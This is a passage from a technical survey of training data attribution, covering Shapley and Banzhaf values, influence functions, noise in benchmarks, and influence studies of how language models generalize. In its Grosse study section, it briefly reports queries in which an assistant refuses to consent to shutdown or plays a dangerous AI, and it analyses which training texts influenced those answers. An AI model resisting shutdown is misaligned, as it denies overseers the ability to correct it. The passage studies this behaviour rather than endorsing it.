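In the CIFAR-10 test, the Banzhaf value's rank correlation between runs was 0.856. Wang and Jia also prove that it tolerates more worst-case noise than any other *semivalue*, a term from economics for a rule that satisfies all the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency. It is also easier to estimate because each value is a difference between averages over random subsets, as in Feldman and Zhang's memorization study, so every trained model helps to estimate every value.

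The Banzhaf values in the duplicate case are 0.275, 0.275 and 0.225. They add up to 0.775 instead of 0.8, which is a problem for dividing a payment but not for ranking data.

A more stable ranking isn't always more accurate. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in each of 13 datasets, then flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples as mislabeled. Banzhaf values worked best on six of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.22, compared with 0.15 for Shapley values and about 0.1 for random guessing. On a fraud dataset, Shapley values scored 0.65 and Banzhaf values scored 0.47.

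### In-Run Data Shapley

Retraining on subsets is impractical for language models. It also measures an example's average value to a training procedure rather than its contribution to a particular model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which treats each gradient update as a separate cooperative game.

1. At step $t$, the players are the examples in the batch $B_t$. For any subset $S$ of the batch, imagine updating the parameters with $S$ alone, giving $\theta_{t+1}(S)=\theta_t-\eta_t\sum_{i\in S}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$.
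2. The utility of $S$ is the resulting fall in the validation loss, $U_t(S)=f_q(\theta_t)-f_q(\theta_{t+1}(S))$.
3. A Taylor expansion approximates this fall without performing the update. With $H_q$ for the Hessian of the validation loss,

$$U_t(S)\approx\eta_t\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f_q^\top g_i-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\sum_{i,j\in S}g_i^\top H_q\,g_j.$$

4. The first sum has one term per example, so each example keeps its own. The second contains terms for pairs, and symmetry divides each pair's contribution equally. The Shapley value for this step is therefore

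$$\eta_t\nabla f_q^\top g_i-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_i^\top H_q\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j.$$

5. By linearity, adding up an example's values over all steps gives its value for the whole run.

The regression $y=wx$ shows the effect of the second term. Training starts at $w=0$ with $\eta=0.01$, the query is $(4,4)$, and the batch contains $(2,2)$ and $(3,4)$. The first-order values are 0.64 and 1.92, which add up to 2.56, but the loss actually falls by 2.355. The second-order values are 0.589 and 1.766, and their sum matches the actual fall because the loss is quadratic. The correction lowers both values because the two examples push $w$ in the same direction. For the same reason, copies of an example in one batch reduce each other's value.

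The first-order version equals the step-by-step TracIn score, so it also doesn't account for how later steps undo or amplify an earlier one. The second-order version corrects only for interactions between examples in the same batch. Each step also starts from parameters produced by training on the full dataset, so the sum of these per-step games satisfies the Shapley axioms but doesn't describe what would happen if we trained on a subset from the beginning.

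The method is fast because it never builds each example's gradient. In a simple layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their output gradients, and ordinary training already computes these vectors. On GPT-2 small, computing first-order values added almost no time to training, while computing second-order values roughly doubled the training time.

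Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained this model on about 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those texts reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. That saving doesn't account for the first training run, which was needed to calculate the values.

For a mathematical validation text, general web pages helped in the first few steps, then had negative values, and finally contributed almost nothing. Papers from ArXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest.

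Another test used rewritten versions of training texts as validation data. When a rewrite kept only the topic, the original ranked about 142nd on average by Shapley value among some 320,000 training texts. It ranked 292nd with an influence function and 20,917th with BM25, a text-search formula based on shared words. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that creators may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The rankings suggest that the originals affected the model's performance on the rewrites, but the team did not retrain the model without them to confirm this.

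The validation data must be available before training starts, although saved checkpoints allow a later approximation. The fast calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a first-order formula for Adam that replaces each training gradient with the direction of Adam's update. The original fast calculation does not work for this formula, so the method needs another way to compute it quickly.

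### The choice of utility function

The axioms apply only after someone has chosen a utility function. In the duplicate case, squaring each accuracy gain before calculating values leaves the order of the subsets from worst to best unchanged. But it moves $B$ from last place to first, with a Shapley value of 0.217, compared with 0.212 each for $A$ and $A'$.

Diehl and Wilson (2025) measured how much the choice of utility function matters on real data in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Some subsets may be too small for the training method. For example, ordinary regression with 100 inputs has no unique solution with 80 records. An analyst could defensibly either add a penalty or treat the subset as worthless. On a credit dataset, changing the size below which subsets counted as worthless could change the median example's payout by about five times the average payout.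 With little extra computation, a dishonest analyst could search for the acceptable utility function that pays a favored supplier most.

Banzhaf values are less sensitive to small subsets, but Diehl and Wilson found them about as sensitive as Shapley values to other choices. Leave-one-out rankings don't depend on small subsets, and squaring the gains cannot change their order. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) reports that Shapley values can also change with noise in the validation set or different coverage of borderline cases, even when the validation data comes from the same distribution.

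### Copies, shell companies and privacy

A supplier can gain by copying data. If only $A$ and $B$ exist, their Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.25. If the owner of $A$ adds a copy, $A'$, the owner's total rises to 0.567 and $B$'s value falls to 0.233, although the model is no better. The combined Banzhaf value of $A$ and $A'$ stays at 0.55. But if a buyer divides a fixed sum in proportion to Banzhaf values, the owner of $A$ still gains by copying, because $B$'s Banzhaf value falls.

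Treating each supplier as one player removes the gain in this case, since $A$ and $A'$ together are then worth 0.55. The owner can get around this by registering two companies. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a *shell company attack* and proves that splitting a group raises its expected total under a condition that often holds when additional data brings diminishing returns. The paper proposes paying each group the sum of its examples' individual Shapley values, which makes splitting pointless. This does not stop copying, however, because the owner of $A$ and $A'$ would receive 0.567 with one company or two. Royalty schemes for generative models have to deal with both splitting and copying if they use Shapley values.

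Publishing the values can also reveal private information, because each value depends on everyone else's data. The usual protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a published result. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) argues that this limit conflicts with the purpose of valuation, which is to measure each record's effect, and that adding noise to existing methods doesn't resolve the conflict.

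### Selecting data by Shapley value

Choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values does not always produce the best smaller training set. In the duplicate case, $A$ and $A'$ have the two highest values, but together they give an accuracy gain of only 0.6. Either of the other pairs gives 0.8, so a random pair would do better on average.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show that this problem is general. In one of their examples, three suppliers each hold a different kind of data, and each kind adds a third to accuracy, so any two suppliers are equally good. In another, suppliers 1 and 2 both hold the same two kinds and supplier 3 holds the remaining kind, so suppliers 1 and 2 together reach an accuracy of $2/3$, while suppliers 1 and 3 reach 1. Every Shapley value is $1/3$ in both examples, so the values alone cannot show which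 situation applies.

The Shapley calculation reduces $2^n-1$ utilities to $n$ values. For any two subsets and any set of Shapley values, one utility function with those values favors the first subset and another favors the second. If nothing more is known about the utility, no test based on Shapley values can be guaranteed to beat guessing which subset is better. The same argument applies to leave-one-out and Banzhaf values.

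This is a worst-case result, and real utilities are not arbitrary. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that Shapley selection is optimal when the utility rises with a sum of fixed weights, one per example. Shapley selection also separates good data from bad if replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility. In their experiments with logistic regression, Shapley selection was about as good as random selection on clean data. When many labels were wrong, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

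Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, respond by changing how the values are used. Their method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value $\mathrm{SV}_i(v)$ for each validation example $v$, which takes almost no extra computation. It then builds the training set $M$ one example at a time, each time adding the example that most increases

$$\sum_v-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\mathrm{SV}_i(v)\Big),$$

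where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. As the total for a validation example grows, further contributions to it count for less. After NASH chooses $A$, a duplicate adds mostly to totals that are already high, so $B$ becomes more attractive.

NASH beat both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size in the main tests, including on data without added label errors. Once the Shapley values were computed, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took less than a minute. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on a small language task, so the tests don't show whether NASH works for selecting pretraining data.

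## Training noise, group effects and tests of attribution methods

Most attribution methods give each training example one score per query. The score is hard to check because training is random, and it can be misleading because the combined effect of several examples often differs from the sum of their individual effects. Both problems also distort the tests used to compare methods.

### How large training noise is

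*Training noise* is the variation between models trained on the same data. Vary and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 by training a small image classifier on 300 random halves of the training set, with 40 seeds for each half. For a typical query image, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance in the output as the choice of half.

We can use this ratio to estimate the size of one image's effect if we assume that effects add up. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the output across halves after the noise is averaged out. With 50,000 images, the typical effect of one image is about $2s/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or $0.009s$. The standard deviation between seeds is $\sqrt{3.43}\,s$, or $1.85s$, which is about 200 times as large. Measuring the typical effect with a standard error of half its size would take about 340,000 runs with the image and as many without it. Measuring an effect 20 times as large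 with the same relative precision would take about 860 runs of each kind.

### Attribution to a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat this randomness as part of what attribution should predict. Training on a dataset $D$ produces a distribution of possible models, and each run draws one model from it. Distributional attribution estimates how this distribution would change if an example were missing from $D$. The change can be measured as a difference in the average output or its variance, or as the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

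These measures can pick out different examples. In a regression with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining without those images did reduce it. Someone who needs repeatable training runs could use such a list, which a ranking by average effect would not provide.

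They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test. Removing one example changes the distribution so little that a few runs cannot detect the change, so even a correct estimate will correlate poorly with the measured effects. In their experiments, common methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. The near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found for retraining from scratch may therefore partly reflect noise. But a useless method would also correlate poorly with noisy measurements, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that influence functions work.

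### Influence functions without a single minimum

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has one minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues drop that assumption and start from unrolling. They prove that, in a long enough run, the unrolled derivative $r$ for reducing the weight of example $k$ settles at a solution of $Hr = \nabla\ell_k$, where $H$ is the Hessian. If $H$ is invertible, this gives the influence formula. If the loss is flat in some directions, the equation determines $r$ only in the other directions.

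This holds at whichever minimum a run reaches. We can approximate a model trained without example $k$ by training on all the examples and adding $r/n$ to the parameters.

Suppose half of all training runs end at a minimum at $w=-1$ and half at a minimum at $w=1$, and deleting an example increases $w$ by 0.01 at both minima. A run with the example and a run without it may end at different minima, so their values of $w$ may differ by about 2. The influence estimate is 0.01 at either minimum, which is the correct shift for that minimum. However, the estimate doesn't include changes in how many runs end at each minimum, which removing data might cause by redirecting some runs early in training.

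The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink gradually while training continues indefinitely, and the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions. On a small regression task, the correlation between influence functions and full unrolling rose to about 0.9 late in training. Language model training usually stops much earlier, so the result explains how influence functions can work in deep networks but doesn't guarantee that they do.

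A separate proof covers models drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta J(\theta)}$, where $J$ is the training loss. As $\beta$ grows, these models concentrate at the lowest loss. Under further conditions, the influence formula then gives the small parameter shift that best matches the distribution of models obtained without the example.

### Why effects do not add up

Predicting a group's effect by adding its examples' scores assumes that each example has the same effect whatever else is in the training set. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on many kinds of groups from real datasets. The predicted effects correlated well with the actual ones, even when the errors were large. The paper's theory implies that this correlation arises only under certain conditions, so it depends on the data. Similar leverage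 across examples may partly explain the correlation, as it does for single examples.

Finding the most influential group is harder than ranking groups already chosen. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies this problem. Scoring examples one at a time and taking those with the highest scores can fail even in linear regression. For example, fitting $y=wx$ to two copies of the point $(3,29)$, two copies of $(1,1)$ and the point $(1,34)$ gives a slope of exactly 10. We want to find the two points whose removal would raise it most.

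| Points removed | New slope | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of (3, 29) | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| One copy of (1, 1) | 10.45 | 0.45 |
| Both copies of (1, 1) | 10.95 | 0.95 |
| One copy of each | 11.09 | 1.09 |
| Both copies of (3, 29) | 12.00 | 2.00 |

If we choose the two points with the largest individual effects, we remove both copies of $(1,1)$ and get less than half of the possible rise. Removing one copy of $(3,29)$ has little effect because the other copy still holds the line in place. If we recalculate the effects after each removal, we remove one copy of each point, which is better but still not the best pair. Checking every pair would find the best one in this example, but 50,000 images form about 1.25 billion pairs.

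The same problem affects data selection. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a test on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing that trained a small network from scratch on 500 to 5,000 selected examples. It found that ordinary influence scores selected worse training sets than random choice did, because the highest-scoring examples left out entire classes.

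### Datamodels with interactions

A linear datamodel also gives each example a fixed weight. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* replaces the weighted sum with a formula that can represent interactions between groups of data. Let $z_j$ be 1 if the training set includes group $j$ and 0 otherwise. If answering a query requires facts from both group 1 and group 2, the model's accuracy on it is $z_1z_2$. If either group is enough, the accuracy is $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. In both cases, the effect of adding group 2 depends on whether group 1 is present, so no fixed weight for group 2 is correct for every training set.

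A formula with every possible interaction among $d$ groups has $2^d$ coefficients, or 16.8 million for 24 groups. The tensor-network approach avoids this by using a sum of $R$ products:

$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\big(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j\big).$$

With 24 groups and $R=5$, the formula has only 240 parameters. Each product can involve all 24 groups, so it can capture interactions among many groups if a few products are enough to describe them. Another version, the *tensor train*, replaces the sum of products with a chain of small arrays, one for each group.

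In the main test, each query required a model to apply several arithmetic relations in sequence, such as adding 4 and then adding 7. Some of the 24 groups taught the same relation, and others taught different ones. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each sampled subset and fitted several datamodels to the results. The last column of the table gives the error in predicting the effect of jointly removing all the groups that teach one required relation.

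| Datamodel | Error with 512 subsets | Error with 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| With pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely improved the linear datamodel, so most of its error comes from its linear form rather than from a shortage of subsets.

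The gains were smaller on ordinary tasks. For Qwen2-7B fine-tuned on examples about sport and music, the sum of products explained 67% of the variance in new results, compared with 58% for the linear datamodel. For a news classifier, the tensor train did slightly better than simpler formulas when 128 subsets were observed, but simpler nonlinear formulas did better across the full range of subset counts. These experiments don't establish that strong interactions are common in ordinary fine-tuning, and they cover small numbers of groups, not the thousands of individual examples that most attribution methods score.

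### What each test rewards

Researchers test attribution methods in several ways, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

| Test | Procedure | What earns a high score | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | Retrain without one example at a time | Accurate effects of single examples | Influence shared among copies; small effects hidden by noise |
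| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Retrain on random subsets | Accurate sums of many small effects | The effect of removing a whole group of related examples |
| Removal test | Remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain | Influential examples near the top | Errors lower in the ranking |
| Planted examples | Add known examples and look for them in the ranking | Finding the planted examples | Whether those examples caused the behavior |

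The LDS is a poor test of influence shared by many copies of the same text. Suppose 40 web pages carry the same false sentence. The chance that a random half of the data leaves out all 40 is about one in a trillion, so the test will almost never measure what happens when the sentence disappears. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the score also uses only average outputs. They propose versions that compare changes in variance or in the whole distribution.

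Removal tests can be practical for larger models because they need few retrainings. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on text that included biosecurity material, then used MAGIC to rank individual tokens by their effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. MAGIC clearly found tokens that affected the test, but a simple search for biology terms might also beat random removal, and this comparison doesn't show how much better MAGIC is than such a search.

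The team's Bergson library includes a set of invented facts for testing attribution methods on models too large to retrain repeatedly. The test measures how high a method ranks the training documents that logically imply each fact, but a method can pass by matching the documents' wording or subject.

### Correcting the LDS for noise

Training noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect attribution method. Let $\lambda$ be the variance caused by the seed divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. (This is not the damping constant.) Averaging $R$ seeds per subset reduces the noise variance to $1/R$ of its original value. The remaining noise doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs, but it multiplies the variance of the outputs by $1+\lambda/R$. A true correlation of $\rho$ therefore reads as

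$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Using more subsets will not fix this, because the formula depends only on the number of seeds. The table shows what measured correlation a true correlation of 0.50 would produce in the three settings Vary and colleagues studied. BERT was fine-tuned on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
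|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.462 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.495 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.458 | 0.491 | 0.498 |

On CIFAR-10 with five seeds, a method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would score only 0.77. Scores from different settings are therefore hard to compare without knowing the noise ratio and the number of seeds. The language models may have less noise partly because every run started from the same pretrained parameters, while the image classifiers started from random ones.

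Vary and colleagues correct the score by estimating the noise and subtracting it:

1. Retrain on each subset with at least two seeds.
2. Calculate the variance between seeds for each subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates the noise variance.
3. Average the outputs for each subset and calculate the variance of these averages. Subtract the noise variance divided by $R$.
4. Use the reduced variance to calculate the correlation.

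On CIFAR-10, if the variance caused by the subsets is 1, the averages over two seeds have a variance of $1+3.43/2=2.715$. A true correlation of 0.50 is then measured as 0.303. Subtracting the estimated noise variance of 1.715 from the total variance corrects the correlation to 0.50.

The correction frees computation for more subsets. Without it, a tester with a fixed number of retrainings must choose between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce random error. In the tests, corrected results from two seeds reproduced the standard five-seed score just as accurately with a half to a fifth as many retrainings. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, while the LDS uses rank correlation. Converting between them assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian, which was a good approximation in these tests.

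Using few subsets adds another bias. With $M$ subsets, the average error in the measured Spearman correlation is $3(\tau-\rho_s)/(M+1)$, where $\rho_s$ is the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is the true Kendall correlation. If $\rho_s=0.48$ and $\tau=0.33$, the measured Spearman correlation with ten subsets averages 0.44. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove this error, but an exact correction exists. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

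Attribution scores are noisy too, so averaging them over several models often helps. Vary and colleagues could usually use the disagreement between just two models to predict how much a larger set would improve the LDS.

### Four methods on GPT-2

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, using 50 queries and 400 retrained models. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

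| Method | What it uses | LDS | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The exact derivative of the training run | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

Methods that follow training more closely scored higher, and Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full unrolling that fits the computing budget. They make exceptions for users with many queries, who can reuse stored gradients, and for models whose training checkpoints are not public.

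However, a fixed seed probably explains part of MAGIC's lead, as in its earlier tests. With a new seed for each subset and a noise ratio of 0.39, even a perfect prediction of the average output would score about 0.85, compared with MAGIC's 0.983.

EK-FAC's score also depends on how it is tested. In a similar GPT-2 experiment, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC, compared with 0.257 here. They averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten models and the retraining results over five seeds, and they used smaller training batches. The experiments don't separate the effects of these changes, but together they changed the LDS more than switching from EK-FAC to SOURCE did in the table.

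### Simple baselines and agreement between methods

Many users care more about whether a method helps with a particular task than about how well it predicts the effects of retraining. DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark from Cathy Jiao and colleagues, tests attribution methods on three such tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts back to training examples. No method was best at all three, and attribution methods did not consistently beat simpler baselines.

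Attribution methods that perform about equally well on similar tasks might also rank the training data similarly. To test this, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, a model's internal activations, text embeddings from separate models, or word overlap. They used seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned with LoRA on five datasets, and 1,000 random documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

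Rankings from different families of methods had little in common. Within families, only the embedding methods consistently produced similar full rankings. Gradient similarity and an inverse-Hessian method, for instance, had negligible rank correlation on average. Word-matching scores often reflected repeated instructions and prompt templates rather than the task.

Schoenegger and Roth also checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were from the same family. Accuracy was high between gradient similarity and the inverse-Hessian method, even though their rank correlation was low. They suggest that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents while disagreeing on the full ranking, which might explain why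 the methods perform similarly in practice.

A simpler explanation for that pattern is that the predictor learns a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. Suppose two methods give identical rankings for one query and reversed rankings for another. Their average rank correlation is zero, but the predictor can be right about every pair for both queries. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that one method can replace another, since a user would need to know for each query whether to reverse the ranking.

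## Influence studies of how language models generalize

When a language model solves an arithmetic problem, it may be repeating a solution from its training data or applying a method learned from many examples. The answer looks the same either way, so several teams have used influence functions to look for the difference in the training data. We would expect a few documents containing the answer to have very high influence scores if the model is copying, whereas many documents that demonstrate the method should each have a modest score if it is applying one.

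### Scoring the training data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Grosse and colleagues did the first large study of this kind, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They analyzed four pretrained models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, computer code, mathematics problems and conversations with an AI assistant. The assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model, so the study can help explain how a pretrained model became able to give such answers, but not why the assistant gave them.

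To compute fewer training gradients, the team sometimes scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter can exclude the most interesting cases, where a sequence influences the query without sharing its words.

The team also scored unfiltered sequences against many queries at once. To fit the query gradients in memory, they compressed each layer's gradient to a matrix of rank 32, which hardly changed the scores. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000. Most of the analyses scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which was only a fraction of the training data.

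### Findings that rest on measured scores

Influence was spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Few sequences scored above 0.1, and a score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence would make the completion about 10% more likely. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models learned typical responses from many sequences together. They also confirmed that the method can detect plain memorization. When they tried six famous passages that the assistant could recite, the top-ranked sequences always contained the exact text.

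Training sequences in one language also had more influence on queries in another in larger models. The team took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same sequences again. Their influence on the translated queries was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Two queries are a small sample, but both showed this pattern.

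Word order had a surprisingly strong effect on influence scores. Researchers wrote possible training sentences for the invented fact "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and calculated the influence of each. Rewordings kept a high score as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence made no further difference. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone, not from its connection with the presidency. Word order had the same effect in translation. In one example, English text followed by its Mandarin translation scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order reduced the score to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

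A possible explanation is that a model's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers form its predictions. Training on a sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the model reads the name without making it more likely to produce the name. But Grosse and colleagues point out that actual training might connect the two orders in ways that these local estimates miss.

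Influence scores can also be divided among layers. Averaged over 50 queries, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter network. For simple facts and memorized quotations, it was mostly in the upper layers, while for mathematics, code and translation, more of it was in the middle layers.

All these measurements are estimates of influence. The team checked them against the proximal Bregman response function on models of up to 810 million parameters, but did not retrain any language model without the high-scoring text.

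### Findings that rest on reading examples

The best-known finding is that larger models generalize more abstractly. It comes mainly from reading the training sequences ranked most influential for each query. In one query, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, they included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

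For a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential training example for the smallest model was a legal document about clips in an elevator accident, while one for the largest model was a passage that worked through sums and averages. For a piece of code with meaningless variable names, the most influential sequences for the largest model included the same search algorithm in another programming language.

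The examples look more relevant than the raw rankings because Grosse and colleagues usually left out sequences that got nearly all their influence from a few tokens, which often seemed irrelevant. They measured this concentration with a ratio of two vector norms, which is 1 when a single token has all the influence and about 0.04 when 512 tokens share it equally. They treated sequences above two thirds as spurious, though they could not tell whether these were errors or real influences. Paid readers who summarized the top sequences for seven queries judged most of them relevant, but a reader can often find some connection between two texts.

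After reading examples, the team also suggested that the assistant was imitating its training data when it played a dangerous AI. For three such queries, the most influential training sequences for the largest model were mostly science fiction or articles about AI risk. None of them contained complex plans, which the team took as weak evidence that the model was not planning. But if a model learns to plan from a very large number of texts, none of those texts need to rank near the top.

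### Facts and reasoning in two Cohere models

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to reasoning. The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across the models' pretraining data.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the world's highest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. Each got half of the factual questions right. For both models, 20 of the reasoning questions required calculating the slope of a line between two points. The other 20 were two-step sums such as $(7-4)\times 7$ for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The team chose types of reasoning problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time.

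The query was the model's whole answer, including its written reasoning. A long or surprising answer has more room to become more probable, so the team divided each score by the answer's information content, $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$.

Ruis and colleagues then compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the questions used different numbers. Such correlations appeared in three of the four combinations of model and task, and were strongest for slopes in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation, and neither did most pairs of questions from different reasoning tasks.

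With 5 million documents, a correlation as small as 0.003 would be statistically significant, so a significant correlation doesn't necessarily mean the questions have much in common. Shared wording could also produce a correlation. To test for this, the team repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. However, some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the answers laid out their steps.

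Individual documents also had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. Their total influence varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model.

### Where the answers and the code appeared

The team also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, perhaps because the larger model's questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found answers only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. They counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents.

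This contrast matters only if the sample contained answers to the reasoning questions. A search of part of the sample found lower-ranked documents containing steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and a complete answer for one. For slopes and linear equations, it found only three such steps. The absence of answers from the top-ranked documents is therefore fair evidence against copying in arithmetic, but much weaker evidence in the other two tasks.

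Many top documents instead explained the method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and for all 20 in the larger, the top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematics. Some were short programs that subtract one pair of coordinates from another and divide. Ruis and colleagues call knowledge of such methods *procedural knowledge*, and conclude that the models reason by combining it rather than by retrieving answers.

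Code was common among the top documents for reasoning questions in general. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as in the training data, and other code about twice as often. But code was also overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores. These results show that code strongly affects the answers, but adding more code would not necessarily make a model reason better.

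### Other readings, and what retraining would add

The scores might also fit the opposite conclusion, that the model learned its reasoning from a few rare documents that the sample missed. If a training set has a trillion tokens, a sample of 2.5 billion covers 0.25% of it and would miss all ten copies of a document about 97.5% of the time. The sampled documents might then have weak, general effects, and the scores would look much like those in the study.

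Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, the scores correlated within tasks, and the control questions mostly showed no such correlation. They also doubt that a model would need rare documents to learn subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. These are good reasons, at least for arithmetic. In the larger model, however, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, the reverse of what we would expect if the model draws on a broad set of documents to reason. To explain this, they suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it.

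Retraining could test whether models learn how to calculate slopes or retrieve answers they have seen. We could train one model without documents that explain the calculation, and another without documents that contain the answers to particular slope questions. Removing the explanations should lower accuracy on all slope questions if models learn the procedure, while removing the answers should lower accuracy only on the matching questions if models retrieve them. Training a third model with an equal number of random documents removed would show how much of any change was noise.

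Ruis and colleagues ran a smaller test on fine-tuning data for reasoning and reading comprehension. When they removed the most influential examples and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed random examples or examples chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using influence scores to identify useful fine-tuning examples, but it does not show what the models learned from their pretraining data.

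Other researchers have trained models on procedural data in a different sense. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for sequences that an explicit algorithm generates. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on such abstract data first improves later training on language, code and mathematics. These experiments change the training data, but they don't test whether a web page about slopes teaches a model to calculate them.

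### A controlled test

Neither influence study had an independent way of knowing which documents taught the model a given skill. Sindlinger and colleagues created that knowledge for small models in *Under the Influence*:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
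3. For each remaining question, rank a sample of the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

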